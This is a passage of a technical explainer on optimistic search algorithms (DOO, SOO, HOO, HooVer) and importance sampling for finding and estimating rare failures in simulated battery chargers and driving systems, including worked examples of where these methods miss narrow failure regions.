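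This makes the number of critical events found a poor guide for choosing ρ. If κ falls in proportion to distance, the matching ρ is about 0.71, but HOO found fewer critical events with ρ = 0.7 than with eight of the other nine values. The highest counts come from settings that make the search greedy, which does no harm when κ has one failing region and slopes up towards it. On a function with several peaks, the same settings could keep the search on a lower peak, so a value of ρ tuned on this charger may not suit other systems.

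POO depends less on ρ than HOO does. Its best count is 2.6 times its worst, compared with 5.1 times for HOO. It found more failures than HOO for ρ = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. It found fewer for the other seven values because it always divides its budget between copies with good and bad settings. With an upper limit of 0.99 on ρ, it created 512 copies, which averaged fewer than eight runs each. Grujic and colleagues had expected this pattern, and they still recommend POO or SOO as the first choice for a new problem, where a suitable ρ is unknown. They also suggest running POO with a high upper limit to find a good ρ for HOO.

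### Why DOO and SOO beat HOO and POO

The charger is deterministic, so the repeated visits that HOO needs to shrink its noise term, √(2 ln n / T), are wasted. Suppose κ in a harmless cell is 0.3 below κ in the failing corner. With n = 4,000, the noise term falls to 0.3 only after about 184 runs in that cell. Narrowing the whole parameter space to a cell the size of the failing region takes seven splits, each with a harmless cell on the other side. At 184 runs each, these harmless cells use up about 1,300 runs. HOO with ρ = 0.1 used 1,936 runs on harmless settings, which is of the same order.

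The timing also fits this. All HOO configurations did about equally well for roughly the first 1,300 runs, because the noise term was so large that the allowance hardly mattered. After about 2,750 runs, the number of critical events grew linearly with the budget, but a tester limited to 1,000 slow simulations would not have reached that stage.

DOO has no noise term. With ρ = 0.1 or 0.99 it spent 15 of its 4,000 runs on harmless settings. Even its worst configuration, ρ = 0.9, found more than any version of HOO, POO or SOO. That one exception has a similar cause to HOO's weak middle values. Suppose that κ is 1 in the failing corner and 0.65 in a harmless cell, and that DOO has reached depth 20 in the corner:

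- With ρ = 0.9, the corner cell has b = 1 + 0.9²⁰ = 1.12, and a harmless cell has a higher bound down to depth 7. DOO splits such cells first.
- With ρ = 0.8, the harmless cell loses from depth 5 onwards.
- With ρ = 0.99, the corner cell has b = 1.82, and the harmless cell can never have more than 1.65.

SOO spent about 820 runs on harmless settings, because each of its sweeps starts with the large cells.

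Grujic and colleagues point out that the comparison between DOO and HOO is not entirely fair to HOO. HOO includes a term that allows for noise, but the tests had no noise, and without that term HOO would behave much more like DOO. The gap between them is therefore mostly due to the noise term, and is no reason to prefer DOO for a noisy simulator.

### What a count of failures measures

DOO found 3,985 critical events against 29.4 for plain Monte Carlo, a ratio of 136. No method could have done better, because if a share p of random runs fail, a search in which every run fails finds 1/p times as many failures, and here 1/p is 136. Once a search reaches the failing region and stays there, the ratio depends on how rare failures are in the tested space, not on how well the search works.

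For a tester who wants to know whether the charger can fail, the more relevant measure is the number of runs needed to reach the first critical event. Random sampling needs about 136 on average. DOO with ρ = 0.1 had only 15 harmless runs, so its first critical event came on the 16th run at the latest. That makes DOO about nine times as fast, which is useful if each simulation takes an hour but much smaller than a factor of 136.

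The 15 harmless runs are roughly what one would expect. Each split takes two runs and halves the cell, so reaching a cell that covers a share p of the space takes about 2·log₂(1/p) runs if κ leads the search to the correct half every time. That is 14 runs for p = 0.7% and 40 for p = 10⁻⁶, where random sampling would need a million on average. The advantage of optimistic search therefore grows greatly as failures become rarer, and failures of the charger were far more common than those in the braking case that Henning-Günther and colleagues studied.

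The estimate of 40 runs holds only if κ rises steadily towards the failing region. The charger's κ comes close to this. Grujic and colleagues attribute DOO's good results partly to this simple structure, in which more current and more heat bring the charger closer to failure.

It also means that a much simpler method would probably have worked. In boundary value analysis, a standard technique, engineers test the extremes of each parameter. With two parameters this takes four runs, one at each corner of the rectangle, and one of those corners is 40 °C and 100 amperes. Grujic and colleagues concede that such tests might have found the critical region, but argue that they don't show how large the region is and would probably miss a steep peak in the middle of the space.

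The argument about peaks in the middle is the better one, but the battery study cannot support it because it contains no such peak. Optimistic methods would also have trouble finding a peak that was narrow enough. The argument about size applies to DOO as much as to boundary tests, because DOO's runs did not show how large the region is either. Another argument for guided search, which Grujic and colleagues do not make, is that the number of corners doubles with every parameter, so ten parameters have 1,024 corners and twenty have about a million. But the study did not test any method on more than two parameters.

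### Many failures in one corner

Grujic and colleagues aimed to cover the failing region as fully as possible, and by that standard DOO was the weakest of the optimistic methods. It concentrated its runs in the part of the corner where κ is close to 1 and made almost none in the transition zone, where κ rises from harmless values through 0.8, even though a setting with κ = 0.82 also violates the requirement. To find the temperature at which the charger must start limiting the current, an engineer needs to know where κ crosses 0.8, and thousands of runs deep inside the failing region do not show that.

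To locate the edge of the failing region, a tester needs runs just outside it as well as just inside, so a search that maps the edge perfectly would spend about half its runs on harmless settings. Such a search would score about 2,000 in the table and look only half as good as DOO. HOO with ρ = 0.3 found 1,930 critical events, and Grujic and colleagues judged that its runs, like those of POO and SOO, gave a clear picture of the region. They based this judgement on heat maps and gave no figure for how much of the region each method covered.

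Random sampling is better than DOO for estimating the size of the failing region. Its runs are spread evenly over the whole space, so the share that fail estimates the region's share of the area. One batch of 4,000 runs gives about 0.7%, with a relative error of about 19%. DOO's failure share of 99.6% does not measure the region's size. The whole space is a rectangle of 45 °C by 90 amperes. If the failing region were a square after scaling both ranges to the same length, it would begin at about 36 °C and 92 amperes. Random sampling is weaker at locating the region's edge, because about 29 scattered points inside the region are too few to show its shape.

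Tests of automated vehicles show the same conflict between covering the space of scenarios and finding many critical ones. *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (2024) compares an adaptive method with plain Monte Carlo and with quasi-random sampling, which spreads its points more evenly than chance would. Quasi-random sampling covered the space extremely well but was slow to find critical scenarios. Plain Monte Carlo did poorly at both. The adaptive method draws a sphere around each tested scenario and treats the space inside as covered. When critical and harmless scenarios had spheres of different sizes, the method found more critical scenarios than with equal spheres, but took longer to cover the space.

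A tester can also change the score instead of the algorithm. Maximising κ leads to the worst case, whereas maximising 1 − |κ − 0.8| leads to the edge of the failure region, since that score reaches its maximum of 1 where κ crosses the threshold. This problem is harder because the maximum is a curve instead of a point or a patch, so the number of near-optimal cells keeps growing with depth. With two parameters and κ changing in proportion to distance from that curve, the near-optimality dimension is 1, and DOO's error shrinks like 1/n. That rate would still be adequate for 4,000 runs, but Grujic and colleagues did not try this score.

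### Driving models with random behaviour

The charger study used HOO on a problem without noise, but HOO is more naturally suited to *statistical model checking*, which estimates from simulated runs whether a random system meets a requirement. In 2014, researchers extended HOO to model-checking problems that mix worst-case choices with random events. They tested it on a car that must either stay behind a nearly stationary vehicle or change lanes in front of a fast one, with random reaction times and imprecise sensors. In a simple numerical example, the extended method gave narrower bounds on the probability than a fixed grid for the same effort.

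Musavi and colleagues built HooVer, a tool for such problems, and tested it on three models of cars following each other. The simplest is their cruise-or-brake model. In another, the follower may also speed up, and in the third it can change lanes. The starting positions are uncertain, for example because sensors measure them imprecisely, and HooVer searches for the start most likely to lead to an unsafe gap.

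HooVer first uses multi-fidelity HOO, the version with short runs in large cells, to search for the most dangerous start. It then makes 26,000 further runs from that start to estimate the probability. Since nobody knows ν and ρ for these models, the tool runs the search with three settings and returns the result with the highest probability.

Musavi and colleagues compared HooVer with two existing tools. Storm calculates the exact probability from the model's equations. PlasmaLab, like HooVer, needs only simulated runs. It divides these among the candidate starts, then estimates the probability for the one that looks worst. Neither Storm nor PlasmaLab accepts continuous positions, so the team gave every tool 4,096 possible starts. The table shows averages over ten repetitions, and "error" is the true highest probability minus the estimated one.

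| Model (true highest probability) | Tool | Runs | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two speeds (0.880) | PlasmaLab | 749,711 | 38 s | 0.0017 ± 0.0020 |
| | HooVer, plain HOO | 31,381 | 59 s | 0.0011 ± 0.0025 |
| | HooVer, multi-fidelity | 29,415 | 24 s | 0.0002 ± 0.0020 |
| Three speeds (0.873) | PlasmaLab | 749,711 | 23 s | 0.0022 ± 0.0021 |
| | HooVer, plain HOO | 30,315 | 45 s | 0.0038 ± 0.0113 |
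| | HooVer, multi-fidelity | 28,520 | 26 s | 0.0010 ± 0.0018 |
| Two lanes (0.592) | PlasmaLab | 749,711 | 49 s | 0.0032 ± 0.0026 |
| | HooVer, plain HOO | 31,555 | 111 s | 0.0016 ± 0.0025 |
| | HooVer, multi-fidelity | 28,955 | 76 s | 0.0007 ± 0.0043 |

Storm took 69 and 89 seconds and one to two gigabytes of memory on the first two models, and ran out of memory on the third. HooVer needed less than 10 megabytes on all three.

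The differences in error between PlasmaLab and HooVer mean little. Estimating a probability of 0.88 from 26,000 runs gives a standard deviation of 0.0020, which matches the table's value for HooVer on the first model. Most of the measured error therefore comes from the final estimate, not the search. The stronger result is that HooVer used about 25 times fewer runs than PlasmaLab. Excluding the 26,000 runs for the final estimate, HooVer's search took about 2,500 to 5,600 runs.

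It is less clear whether PlasmaLab needed all of its 749,711 runs, because Musavi and colleagues gave it the same settings throughout. *Verification and Parameter Synthesis for Stochastic Systems using Optimistic Optimization* (2019) gives a more informative comparison, at several budgets. On larger driving models with up to 18 state variables, up to 8 of them uncertain at the start, HooVer did worse than PlasmaLab at small budgets and better at large ones. HOO's noise term is a likely reason, since HOO also used its early runs in the battery study to reduce uncertainty almost everywhere.

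In *HooVer*, Musavi, Sun and colleagues (2021) present the same tool with HOO-MB, the version of HOO that repeats each chosen setting in a batch. They conclude that the tool is often, but not always, more efficient than PlasmaLab, particularly where the probability changes sharply with the starting state.

These results don't show how HooVer compares with random sampling, because its experiments have no plain Monte Carlo baseline. Failures are also very common in the three small models. From the worst start, between 59% and 88% of runs end in an unsafe gap, so a tester would see failures almost at once. Finding the start where failures are most common is harder, but even that may be easy. In the worked example that Musavi and colleagues give for the simplest model, speeds are whole numbers, so the gap changes in whole units and every starting gap between 18 and 19 is equally dangerous. These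 gaps make up about 8% of the possible starts.

Under those conditions, 34 random starts would have about a 95% chance of including one of the worst starts. Running each 100 times would take 3,400 runs, about as many as HooVer's search used on that model. Random sampling might have done clearly worse on the larger models, where eight uncertain variables make the worst starts much harder to hit by chance. Without that comparison, the tests show that HOO can be more efficient than another guided method, but not how much of the gain comes from optimism.

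The later comparison in *HyHooVer* has the same gap. It compares the new tool with PlasmaLab, plain HOO and BoTorch, a software library for Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next run. The new tool was more efficient than the others on models with many possible states and on functions with steep slopes.

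## Can the search be used to estimate how likely a failure is?

A guided search can help estimate the failure probability p, but the share of its own runs that fail is not a valid estimate. In one configuration of the battery study, 99.6% of DOO's runs failed, compared with 0.7% of random runs. Henning-Günther and colleagues therefore use the search only to learn where failures are likely. They then make a second batch of independent runs, concentrated where failures are likely, and correct the estimate for sampling those places more heavily.

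### Why the share of failures is misleading

The overall share of failures mostly reflects where the search sampled. The share within a single cell is also biased, because the number of runs in a cell depends on earlier results there. Suppose half the settings in a cell fail, and the search makes one run in it and returns for a second only if the first one fails. In half of all searches, the observed share is 0. In the other half, it is 1 or 0.5 with equal chance. The average is 0.375, although the true share is 0.5. *On Exploration, Exploitation and Learning in Adaptive Importance Sampling* (Lu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) describes the same effect, in which each run gives an unbiased estimate for its cell but the average of the runs is biased.

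Importance sampling can correct for an uneven choice of settings if the tester knows the probabilities with which they were chosen. Let f(x) be the density with which settings occur in the tested conditions, and q(x) the density from which the tester draws them. Each failing run counts as f(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and each passing run counts as 0. A failure in a region that the tester samples ten times too often therefore counts as a tenth. The average over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability p, provided that q is above zero wherever a failure can occur.

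DOO and SOO don't meet that condition because each step selects one cell with certainty. Every other cell has zero probability at that step, and weighting the results cannot correct for places that had no chance of being simulated.

The ideal q would draw only failing settings, in proportion to f. Every run would then have weight p, so a single run would give p exactly. But to build this q, the tester would already need to know the failing region and p. A search can instead supply a rough map of the region.

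### Searching first, then sampling afresh

The method of Henning-Günther and colleagues divides the budget of N runs into two parts:

1. Spend N₁ runs on DOO, SOO or SequOOL, and keep the leaves of the final partition tree.
2. Give each leaf a share of the remaining runs, slightly larger if its observed criticality was high.
3. Draw the remaining M = N − N₁ settings independently. For each one, pick a leaf at random according to the shares, then a setting uniformly within that leaf.
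4. Estimate p from these M runs alone.

The second step first rescales all values of κ from the search, so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If m_j is the average rescaled value in leaf j, the leaf's share of the runs is

w_j = (1 + m_j) / Σ_i (1 + m_i).

The added 1 ensures that every leaf gets some runs. It also means that no leaf can get more than twice as many as another. The estimator is

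p̂ = (1/M) · Σ_k 1[κ(x_k) ≥ c] · f(x_k) · V_j / w_j,

where c is the threshold, the bracket is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and V_j is the volume of the leaf that contains x_k. This is the weight f/q from above, because the sampling density inside a leaf is w_j / V_j.

The tree is fixed before the second phase begins, so the M runs are independent and the estimate is unbiased even if the search went badly. A poor tree can only make the estimate less precise. The drawback is that the estimate does not use the N₁ search runs.

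During the search, Henning-Günther and colleagues also simulate a random setting from each cell, rather than the one at its centre as in the usual versions of DOO and SOO. They draw it uniformly, even if some settings in the cell are much rarer on the road than others. Otherwise the search would seldom try the rare settings, which are often the dangerous ones.

### A small example

Suppose one parameter x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and a run fails if x is at least 63/64, so the probability of failure p is 1/64, or about 1.56%. A short search has divided this range into six leaves, whose m_j values rise towards the failing end.

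| Leaf | Share of the space | m_j | Share of the runs, w_j | Sampling rate relative to plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 50% | 0.0 | 11.1% | 0.22 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 25% | 0.2 | 13.3% | 0.53 |
| 3/4 to 7/8 | 12.5% | 0.4 | 15.6% | 1.24 |
| 7/8 to 15/16 | 6.25% | 0.6 | 17.8% | 2.84 |
| 15/16 to 31/32 | 3.125% | 0.8 | 20.0% | 6.40 |
| 31/32 to 1 | 3.125% | 1.0 | 22.2% | 7.11 |

Of 100 runs in the second phase, about 22 land in the last leaf and about 11 of those fail. Each failure is weighted by 1/7.11 = 0.14, so the estimated failure probability is 11.1 × 0.14 / 100 = 0.0156, which is the correct value. Plain Monte Carlo would produce one or two failures in 100 runs, and its relative error would be 79%, compared with 28% here.

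Most of the gain comes from the size of the leaves. If every leaf got the same number of runs, the last leaf would still get 16.7% of them, more than five times its share of the space. The criticality weights raise that 16.7% by a third. The method therefore depends on the search having cut the failing region into small leaves.

Fixing the number of runs in each leaf in advance, for example exactly 22 in the last leaf, lowers the error further, to about 21%. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) states that this kind of stratified sampling can reduce the variance but never increase it.

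### Results on a test function

Henning-Günther and colleagues first tried the method on Mishra's Bird, a standard test function for optimisation with two parameters, several peaks and a maximum of about 106.76. They used N = 10,000 runs, 500 of them for the search, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each algorithm. They set three thresholds and found the true probabilities from 100 million random evaluations, which was feasible because the function is a simple formula. The last three columns of the table are calculated from those probabilities and show how hard each case is for plain Monte Carlo.

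| Threshold | Failure probability | Failures expected in 10,000 random runs | Random batches with no failure | Relative error of plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02336 | 234 | 0% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.00248 | 25 | 0% | 20% |
| 106.5 | 0.0000936 | 0.9 | 39% | 103% |

The two-phase method had a lower average relative error than plain Monte Carlo in every case, with all three search algorithms. It also reduced the variance by up to two orders of magnitude, and the advantage grew as failures became rarer.

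SOO and SequOOL worked better than DOO in this method. Henning-Günther and colleagues attribute this to the aim of the first phase, which is to outline the whole region above the threshold instead of finding one maximum. SOO and SequOOL explore more because they have no allowance for ruling cells out. In the battery study, DOO neglected the transition zone, which supports this explanation because a tree from such a search would leave the edge of the failing region in large cells.

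That explanation fits the test on Mishra's Bird less well, because the allowance there was very large, with ν = 2,000 and ρ = 0.7. A cell at depth 10 with κ = 100 has an optimistic bound of 156, while a harmless cell at depth 7 with κ = 0 has a bound of 165. DOO would therefore split most of the harmless cells down to 1/128 of the space before splitting the peak any further, and 500 runs allow only about 250 splits. DOO may have done worse in this test because it explored too much and left the peak in cells that were too large.

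### Results on the braking scenario

For the car under adaptive cruise control, a search with SOO used 150 of the 1,000 runs. All 40 repetitions found at least one critical event, while most of the Monte Carlo batches found none.

As a rough example, suppose SOO uses 150 of 1,000 runs to search, and the remaining 850 are sampled from its leaves. If each split takes two runs, the search produces about 75 leaves and can reach a depth of about 12, where a leaf covers 1/4,096 of the parameter space. Suppose one such leaf gets 2% of the 850 runs and a quarter of it fails. Those runs would produce about four failures. The failing region covers 0.006% of the space, so 850 runs drawn at random from the whole space would produce 0.05 failures on average.

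Henning-Günther and colleagues report that the variance was several orders of magnitude lower than with plain Monte Carlo. Part of that gap arises because their averages leave out every repetition without a failure. A random batch with one failure in 1,000 runs gives an estimate of 0.001, about 16 times the likely true value, so the estimated variance is also about 16 times too high.

The single-batch example allows a fairer comparison. Its 95% interval for p runs from 2.97 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.81 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a midpoint of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ and a standard error of about 27% of that. Plain Monte Carlo would need roughly 210,000 runs for the same relative error, so if the interval is right, the method used about 200 times fewer runs in this batch.

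### Using the interval to accept or reject a system

Henning-Günther and colleagues treat certification as a statistical test. The authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, θ, and the starting assumption is that the system's failure probability, p, is at least θ. The system passes only if the upper end of the interval for p is below θ.

With θ = 10⁻⁴, the braking system would pass on the example batch, since 9.81 × 10⁻⁵ is just below the limit. A Monte Carlo batch with no failures gives an interval from 0 to 0.00368, which contains θ, so it would not show whether p is below the limit. A batch of 30,000 random runs would show p < 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence only if none of them failed. If p is really 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, the chance of no failures in 30,000 runs is about 15%.

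The search uses κ but not the threshold, so the tester can reuse the same runs if an authority later changes the threshold, and only has to recount the failures. A much higher threshold would leave fewer failures to count, so the interval would be wider relative to p.

If the tester already has good evidence about the failure probability p, Bayesian methods can estimate it accurately even when no run fails. Henning-Günther and colleagues point out that such evidence may be missing for a complex system.

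### Four parameters and one outlier

A second braking experiment also varied the time gap at which the manoeuvre starts (1.25 to 1.8 seconds) and the maximum deceleration (3.2 to 5 metres per second squared). It used a threshold of 0.99 and 20 repetitions. This time the average estimated variance was lower for plain Monte Carlo, but the median was considerably lower for the new method.

One repetition with a far wider interval than the others caused the difference, because a single extreme value can dominate an average of 20 while hardly moving the median. Henning-Günther and colleagues describe such outliers as a general weakness of importance sampling, whose weights are often very uneven, and conclude that their method is clearly better apart from that case.

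That conclusion is too favourable if the outlier came from a failing region that the search missed. The next table extends the earlier calculation with a second failing region of the same size, in a leaf that the search never split. The numbers are invented.

| | Small leaf | Large leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the space | 1/4,096 | 1/16 |
| Share of the 850 runs | 2% | 1.25% |
| Share of the space that fails there | 0.006% | 0.006% |
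| Failures expected in 850 runs | 4.25 | 0.01 |
| Amount that one failure adds to p̂ | 0.000014 | 0.0059 |

The true p is 0.012%. In about 99 of 100 batches, no run hits the failing part of the large leaf, and the estimate is around 0.006%, half the true value. In the remaining batch, one run hits it, and the estimate is 0.59%, almost 50 times too high. The estimate is correct only when averaged over many batches.

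The true variance per run in this example is about 2.5 times that of plain Monte Carlo, because large leaves get too few runs for their size. A leaf contributes v²s/w to the variance, where v is its share of the space, s is the share of the leaf that fails, and w is its share of the runs. A large leaf can therefore add a lot of variance even when s is tiny.

This problem gets worse with more parameters. Twelve levels of cuts halve each range six times when there are two parameters, but only three times when there are four. With four parameters, every leaf is at least an eighth as wide as the full range in each direction, and a failing region can more easily extend from a small leaf into a large one.

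### Why the estimated variance can hide a missed region

The tester calculates the variance from the same 850 runs, so the 99 batches that miss the second region give a standard error of about 0.003%, when the true one is 0.06%. Only the batch that finds the region gives a large estimated variance. The median therefore describes batches that missed the region, and the average, which favoured Monte Carlo, may be the less misleading figure. Twenty repetitions with one outlier are too few to show how common such misses are.

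*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes the same difficulty in general terms. A sampler can seriously underestimate p while producing many failures with moderate weights, and so a well-behaved sample variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a related result in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015). A small estimated variance is necessary for an accurate estimate but does not guarantee one. For any tolerance the tester sets, the estimated variance will probably fall below it after a number of runs that does not depend on the problem.

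Another common check is the *effective sample size*, which *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes as a classic diagnostic. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and it equals the number of runs when all weights are the same. In the invented example, the effective sample size of the failing runs is 4 for a batch with four failures in the small leaf, which looks fine. A fifth failure in the large leaf lowers it to 1.02. The check therefore flags only the batch that found the second region.

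### Limiting the damage

He and Owen recommend a *defensive* component, which means drawing a fixed share α of the runs from the original density f. No weight can then exceed 1/α, and the variance can be at most about 1/α times that of plain Monte Carlo when failures are rare. The mixture of Henning-Günther and colleagues does not include such a component. If all settings are equally likely, adding it only requires replacing each leaf's share w_j with

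α · v_j + (1 − α) · w_j.

With α = 0.5 in the example, one failure in the large leaf adds 0.002 to p̂ instead of 0.0059. The variance from the small leaf roughly doubles, but the total variance falls below that of plain Monte Carlo. The defensive component therefore limits the variance, but the interval is still not trustworthy because about 97% of batches would miss the second region.

A tester can also choose better weights. He and Owen show that the variance is a convex function of the weights, so a computer can reliably find the best ones from a pilot sample. They tested this on a problem with three parameters and p = 6.67 × 10⁻⁵, close to the value in the braking case. The problem had eight separate failing regions, the largest of which accounted for about 94% of p. The mixture had 108 bell-shaped densities of different widths around nine points, plus the defensive component.

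The experiment used 10,000 pilot runs followed by 100,000 final runs, and was repeated 5,000 times. Equal weights reduced the variance to 1/65 of plain Monte Carlo's, and optimised weights reduced it to about 1/1,660. The optimised mixture sent more than 80% of the runs to two densities around the largest region. The rule of Henning-Günther and colleagues could not concentrate the runs this much, because it never gives one leaf more than twice the runs of another.

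However, He and Owen placed eight of their nine points near the failing regions, which a tester of an unknown system cannot do. Strongly unequal weights also make it more likely that a leaf gets too few samples if the pilot missed its failures. He and Owen therefore kept every weight at no less than a tenth of an equal share, and they prove that such a minimum increases the variance only slightly.

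### Learning where to sample during the runs

Lu and colleagues avoid a separate search phase. Their algorithm Daisee starts with a fixed partition and updates the sampling probabilities after each run. A cell's probability is proportional to its estimated contribution plus an optimism boost,

σ = c · τ · √(ln t / T),

where t is the number of runs so far, T the number in this cell, τ a measure of the noise and c a constant. The boost works like the bonus in the slot-machine rule and gives a cell with a few unlucky runs another chance.

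Unlike DOO, Daisee picks each cell at random with a known, nonzero probability, so the tester can weight each run correctly. Its regret measures how far the sampling probabilities are from the ideal ones, and Lu and colleagues prove that the average regret per run shrinks to zero. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) later obtained a much smaller bound on the same kind of regret with little exploration, and its algorithms seemed to do better than Daisee in a direct comparison.

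HiDaisee extends Daisee by also learning the partition. Once a cell has had at least 10 runs, HiDaisee halves it if the effective sample size of those runs is below a chosen fraction of their number. In a test with one parameter, it stopped splitting where the density was high but flat, and continued where the density varied. It did worse at first than Daisee with a fixed partition but ended closer to the target. Lu and colleagues give no regret bound for HiDaisee.

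For rare failures, both algorithms lack the guidance that κ provides. If a run contributes 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, HiDaisee's effective sample size is the number of failures in the cell. Until the first failure, the algorithm can distinguish cells only by how often it has tried them. Finding that failure could take thousands of runs when p = 6 × 10⁻⁵, whereas SOO can use every harmless run to decide where to look next.

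## What happens when the outcome jumps or peaks sharply?

All the methods so far rely on κ falling off gradually around its worst values. If κ jumps or has a very narrow peak, DOO can never find a failure and still report a reassuring upper limit. SOO eventually finds the failure, but the tester cannot know when. A small change to the tent function from the DOO example shows both effects.

### A spike that DOO never finds

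Let κ(x) = 1 − |x − 0.7| as before, except that κ = 1.2 for every x from 0.10 to 0.11. A run fails if κ reaches 1.05, so all the failures lie in this strip, which covers 1% of the parameter space.

DOO uses the allowance that fits the tent, with ν = 1/2 and ρ = 1/3. Its run in the left third, at x = 0.167, misses the strip and gives κ = 0.467, so the left third has b = 0.633. The cell that contains 0.7 always has a b of at least 1. DOO always splits the leaf with the highest b, so it never splits the left third, however large the budget. Its simple regret therefore stays at 0.2 or more. Munos warns of this constant loss when the assumed function is smoother than the real one.

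The cap on κ is now false. After three runs the highest b is 1.033, so a tester with a threshold of 1.05 would stop and conclude that no setting can fail. Further runs lower the cap to 1.004 after nine runs, which only makes the error look more precise. An outcome above the highest b would reveal that the allowance is wrong, but DOO never finds one because it makes no more runs on the left.

| Search | Runs until the first failure |
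|---|---|
| DOO with ν = 1/2 | never |
| SOO without a depth limit | 629 |
| SOO with h_max(t) = √t | 209 |
| SequOOL with a budget of at least 512 splits | 77 |
| 100 evenly spaced settings | at most 100 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 100 on average, 299 for a 95% chance |

SOO finds the strip because every sweep splits the best leaf at the shallowest depth that still has leaves, so every cell is eventually split. To find the strip, it has to split the cell from 0.074 to 0.111, at depth 3. That cell has the third lowest κ of the 27 at its depth, so SOO splits 24 others first, one per sweep. Adding a depth limit shortens the sweeps. The limit slowed SOO down on the plain tent but makes it three times as fast here. SequOOL is faster still because it finishes the large cells first, but with a smaller budget it would skip this cell and never return to it.

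The tester could not have worked out these search times in advance, because they depend on the strip's position and width.

### Which shapes cause trouble

A jump away from the maximum does little harm. Suppose that, instead of having the strip, κ is 0.9 for every x below 0.2. The left third then has b = 1.067, so DOO splits it, but none of the three pieces has a b above 0.956 and DOO never splits any of them. The jump adds two runs. If κ dropped to 0 there instead, it would add none. Bubeck and colleagues note that HOO's weak Lipschitz condition also allows jumps, but it does not allow this drop from 0.9 to 0.5.

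A jump at the maximum is much worse. Suppose κ follows the tent up to x = 0.7 and is 0 beyond it, so that the worst case is right at the drop. The right third now has κ = 0 at its centre and b = 0.167, although it contains the worst case. DOO converges to x = 0.667, the right edge of the middle third, where κ = 0.967. Its cap also settles at 0.967, below the true maximum of 1. SOO does better because it opens the cell from 0.667 to 0.778 by its eleventh sweep at the latest, after at most 99 runs, and finds κ = 0.985 there.

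A narrow peak is hard to find because no run outside it gives any hint of it. The strip is an extreme case because its sides are vertical, but a smooth peak of the same width would be almost as hard to find.

With a pass/fail score, every run returns 0 until one fails, so all the leaves at a given depth tie. DOO then splits the largest leaves first and produces an even grid. SOO does worse because it can split a leaf that only ties the best κ of the sweep, so each sweep continues to the bottom of the tree even though the deeper leaves score no better. After 500 two-way splits without a failure, DOO has no leaf larger than 1/256 of the space, while SOO without a depth limit still has one that covers 1/32.

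A flat top loosens the theoretical bound but makes the search easier, because any setting on it counts as a worst case. However, the tester can no longer use the score to rank severe failures. The battery charger's κ reaches 1 at 63.75 °C, so a run that peaks at 64 °C scores the same as one that peaks at 80 °C.

### Where such shapes come from

Control software often switches between modes. The charger's software abruptly cuts the current from as much as 100 amperes to 20 when the battery passes 40 °C. This causes no jump in κ by itself, because temperature and charge build up gradually from the current, but pauses in charging can cause one. Grujic and colleagues gave the charger *hysteresis*, which generally means that a system switches off at one limit and back on at another. A battery that peaks just below the upper limit never pauses, but one that goes slightly over it has to cool to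 the lower limit before charging resumes. A tiny change in current can therefore add a complete pause to the charging time. If charging time determines the score, a 30-minute pause would raise κ abruptly by 0.056.

Collisions cause larger jumps. Suppose a car fails to notice a pedestrian crossing the road, and κ is the speed at impact. κ is 0 if the pedestrian has just cleared the car's path and equals the car's full speed if they have not. At 1.4 metres per second, a pedestrian is in the path of a two-metre-wide car for about 1.4 seconds. If the tester varies when the pedestrian starts walking over a full minute, the collisions fill a single interval covering about 2.4% of that range, and κ is 0 on both sides of it.

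Failures of the simulation or of the controller's calculations can produce misleading scores. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, tested a motion planner that steers a car by repeatedly solving a small optimisation problem. The car may leave the road, or the solver may find no solution at the start. They scored each run by the car's largest sideways displacement, with a failure threshold of 3.5 metres. When the solver fails at the start, there is no trajectory, so the score is the car's starting position, 1.75 metres. A search for large displacements would therefore treat this failure as a safe run.

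### Is a battery too smooth to have a spike?

Grujic and colleagues argue that their charger meets the smoothness assumption. A sharp peak would mean that small changes in current or air temperature cause large changes in charging time or battery temperature, and they assume that the system is not that sensitive.

The argument is convincing for the battery's temperature, which follows a heat equation and cannot jump. It is weaker for charging time, which also depends on the software and can jump because of pauses with hysteresis. Grujic and colleagues themselves report that these interruptions can lead to very high charging times in the critical region. The interruptions need not produce a narrow spike in κ, but physical inertia alone does not rule one out.

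Grujic and colleagues' random runs are better evidence about whether other regions fail. They describe only one critical region, at high temperatures and currents. If one batch of 4,000 random runs contained no failure elsewhere, any other failing region would cover less than about 0.075% of the space, with 95% confidence. A region 100 times as large as the 10⁻⁶ they give as typical for well-engineered systems could still exist.

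They add that sampling would also be inadequate for finding such steep peaks. That is true for very narrow peaks, so nobody should expect to find them, but being hard to find does not make them less likely.

### How narrow a smooth peak can be

A smooth peak can be very narrow and still within reach. *Verification and Parameter Synthesis for Stochastic Systems using Optimistic Optimization* tests this with the tool HooVer. Instead of a driving model, the test uses a formula for the probability of failure on a square with sides of length 1:

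p(x₁, x₂) = 0.3 · exp(−((x₁ − 0.5)² + (x₂ − 0.5)²) / s)

This is a bell-shaped bump with a peak of 0.3 in the middle. The number s sets its width and ranged from 0.1 down to 0.0003. The part of the bump at least half as high as the peak covers 22% of the square for s = 0.1 and 0.065% for s = 0.0003. At s = 0.0003, a tester would need about 4,600 random starts for a 95% chance of hitting that part at least once. Each start would also need several runs, since a single run only shows whether that run failed.

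As on the larger driving models, PlasmaLab did better at small budgets and HooVer did better at larger ones. HooVer needed more runs to overtake PlasmaLab when the bump was narrower, but with the narrowest bump it ended up much more efficient.

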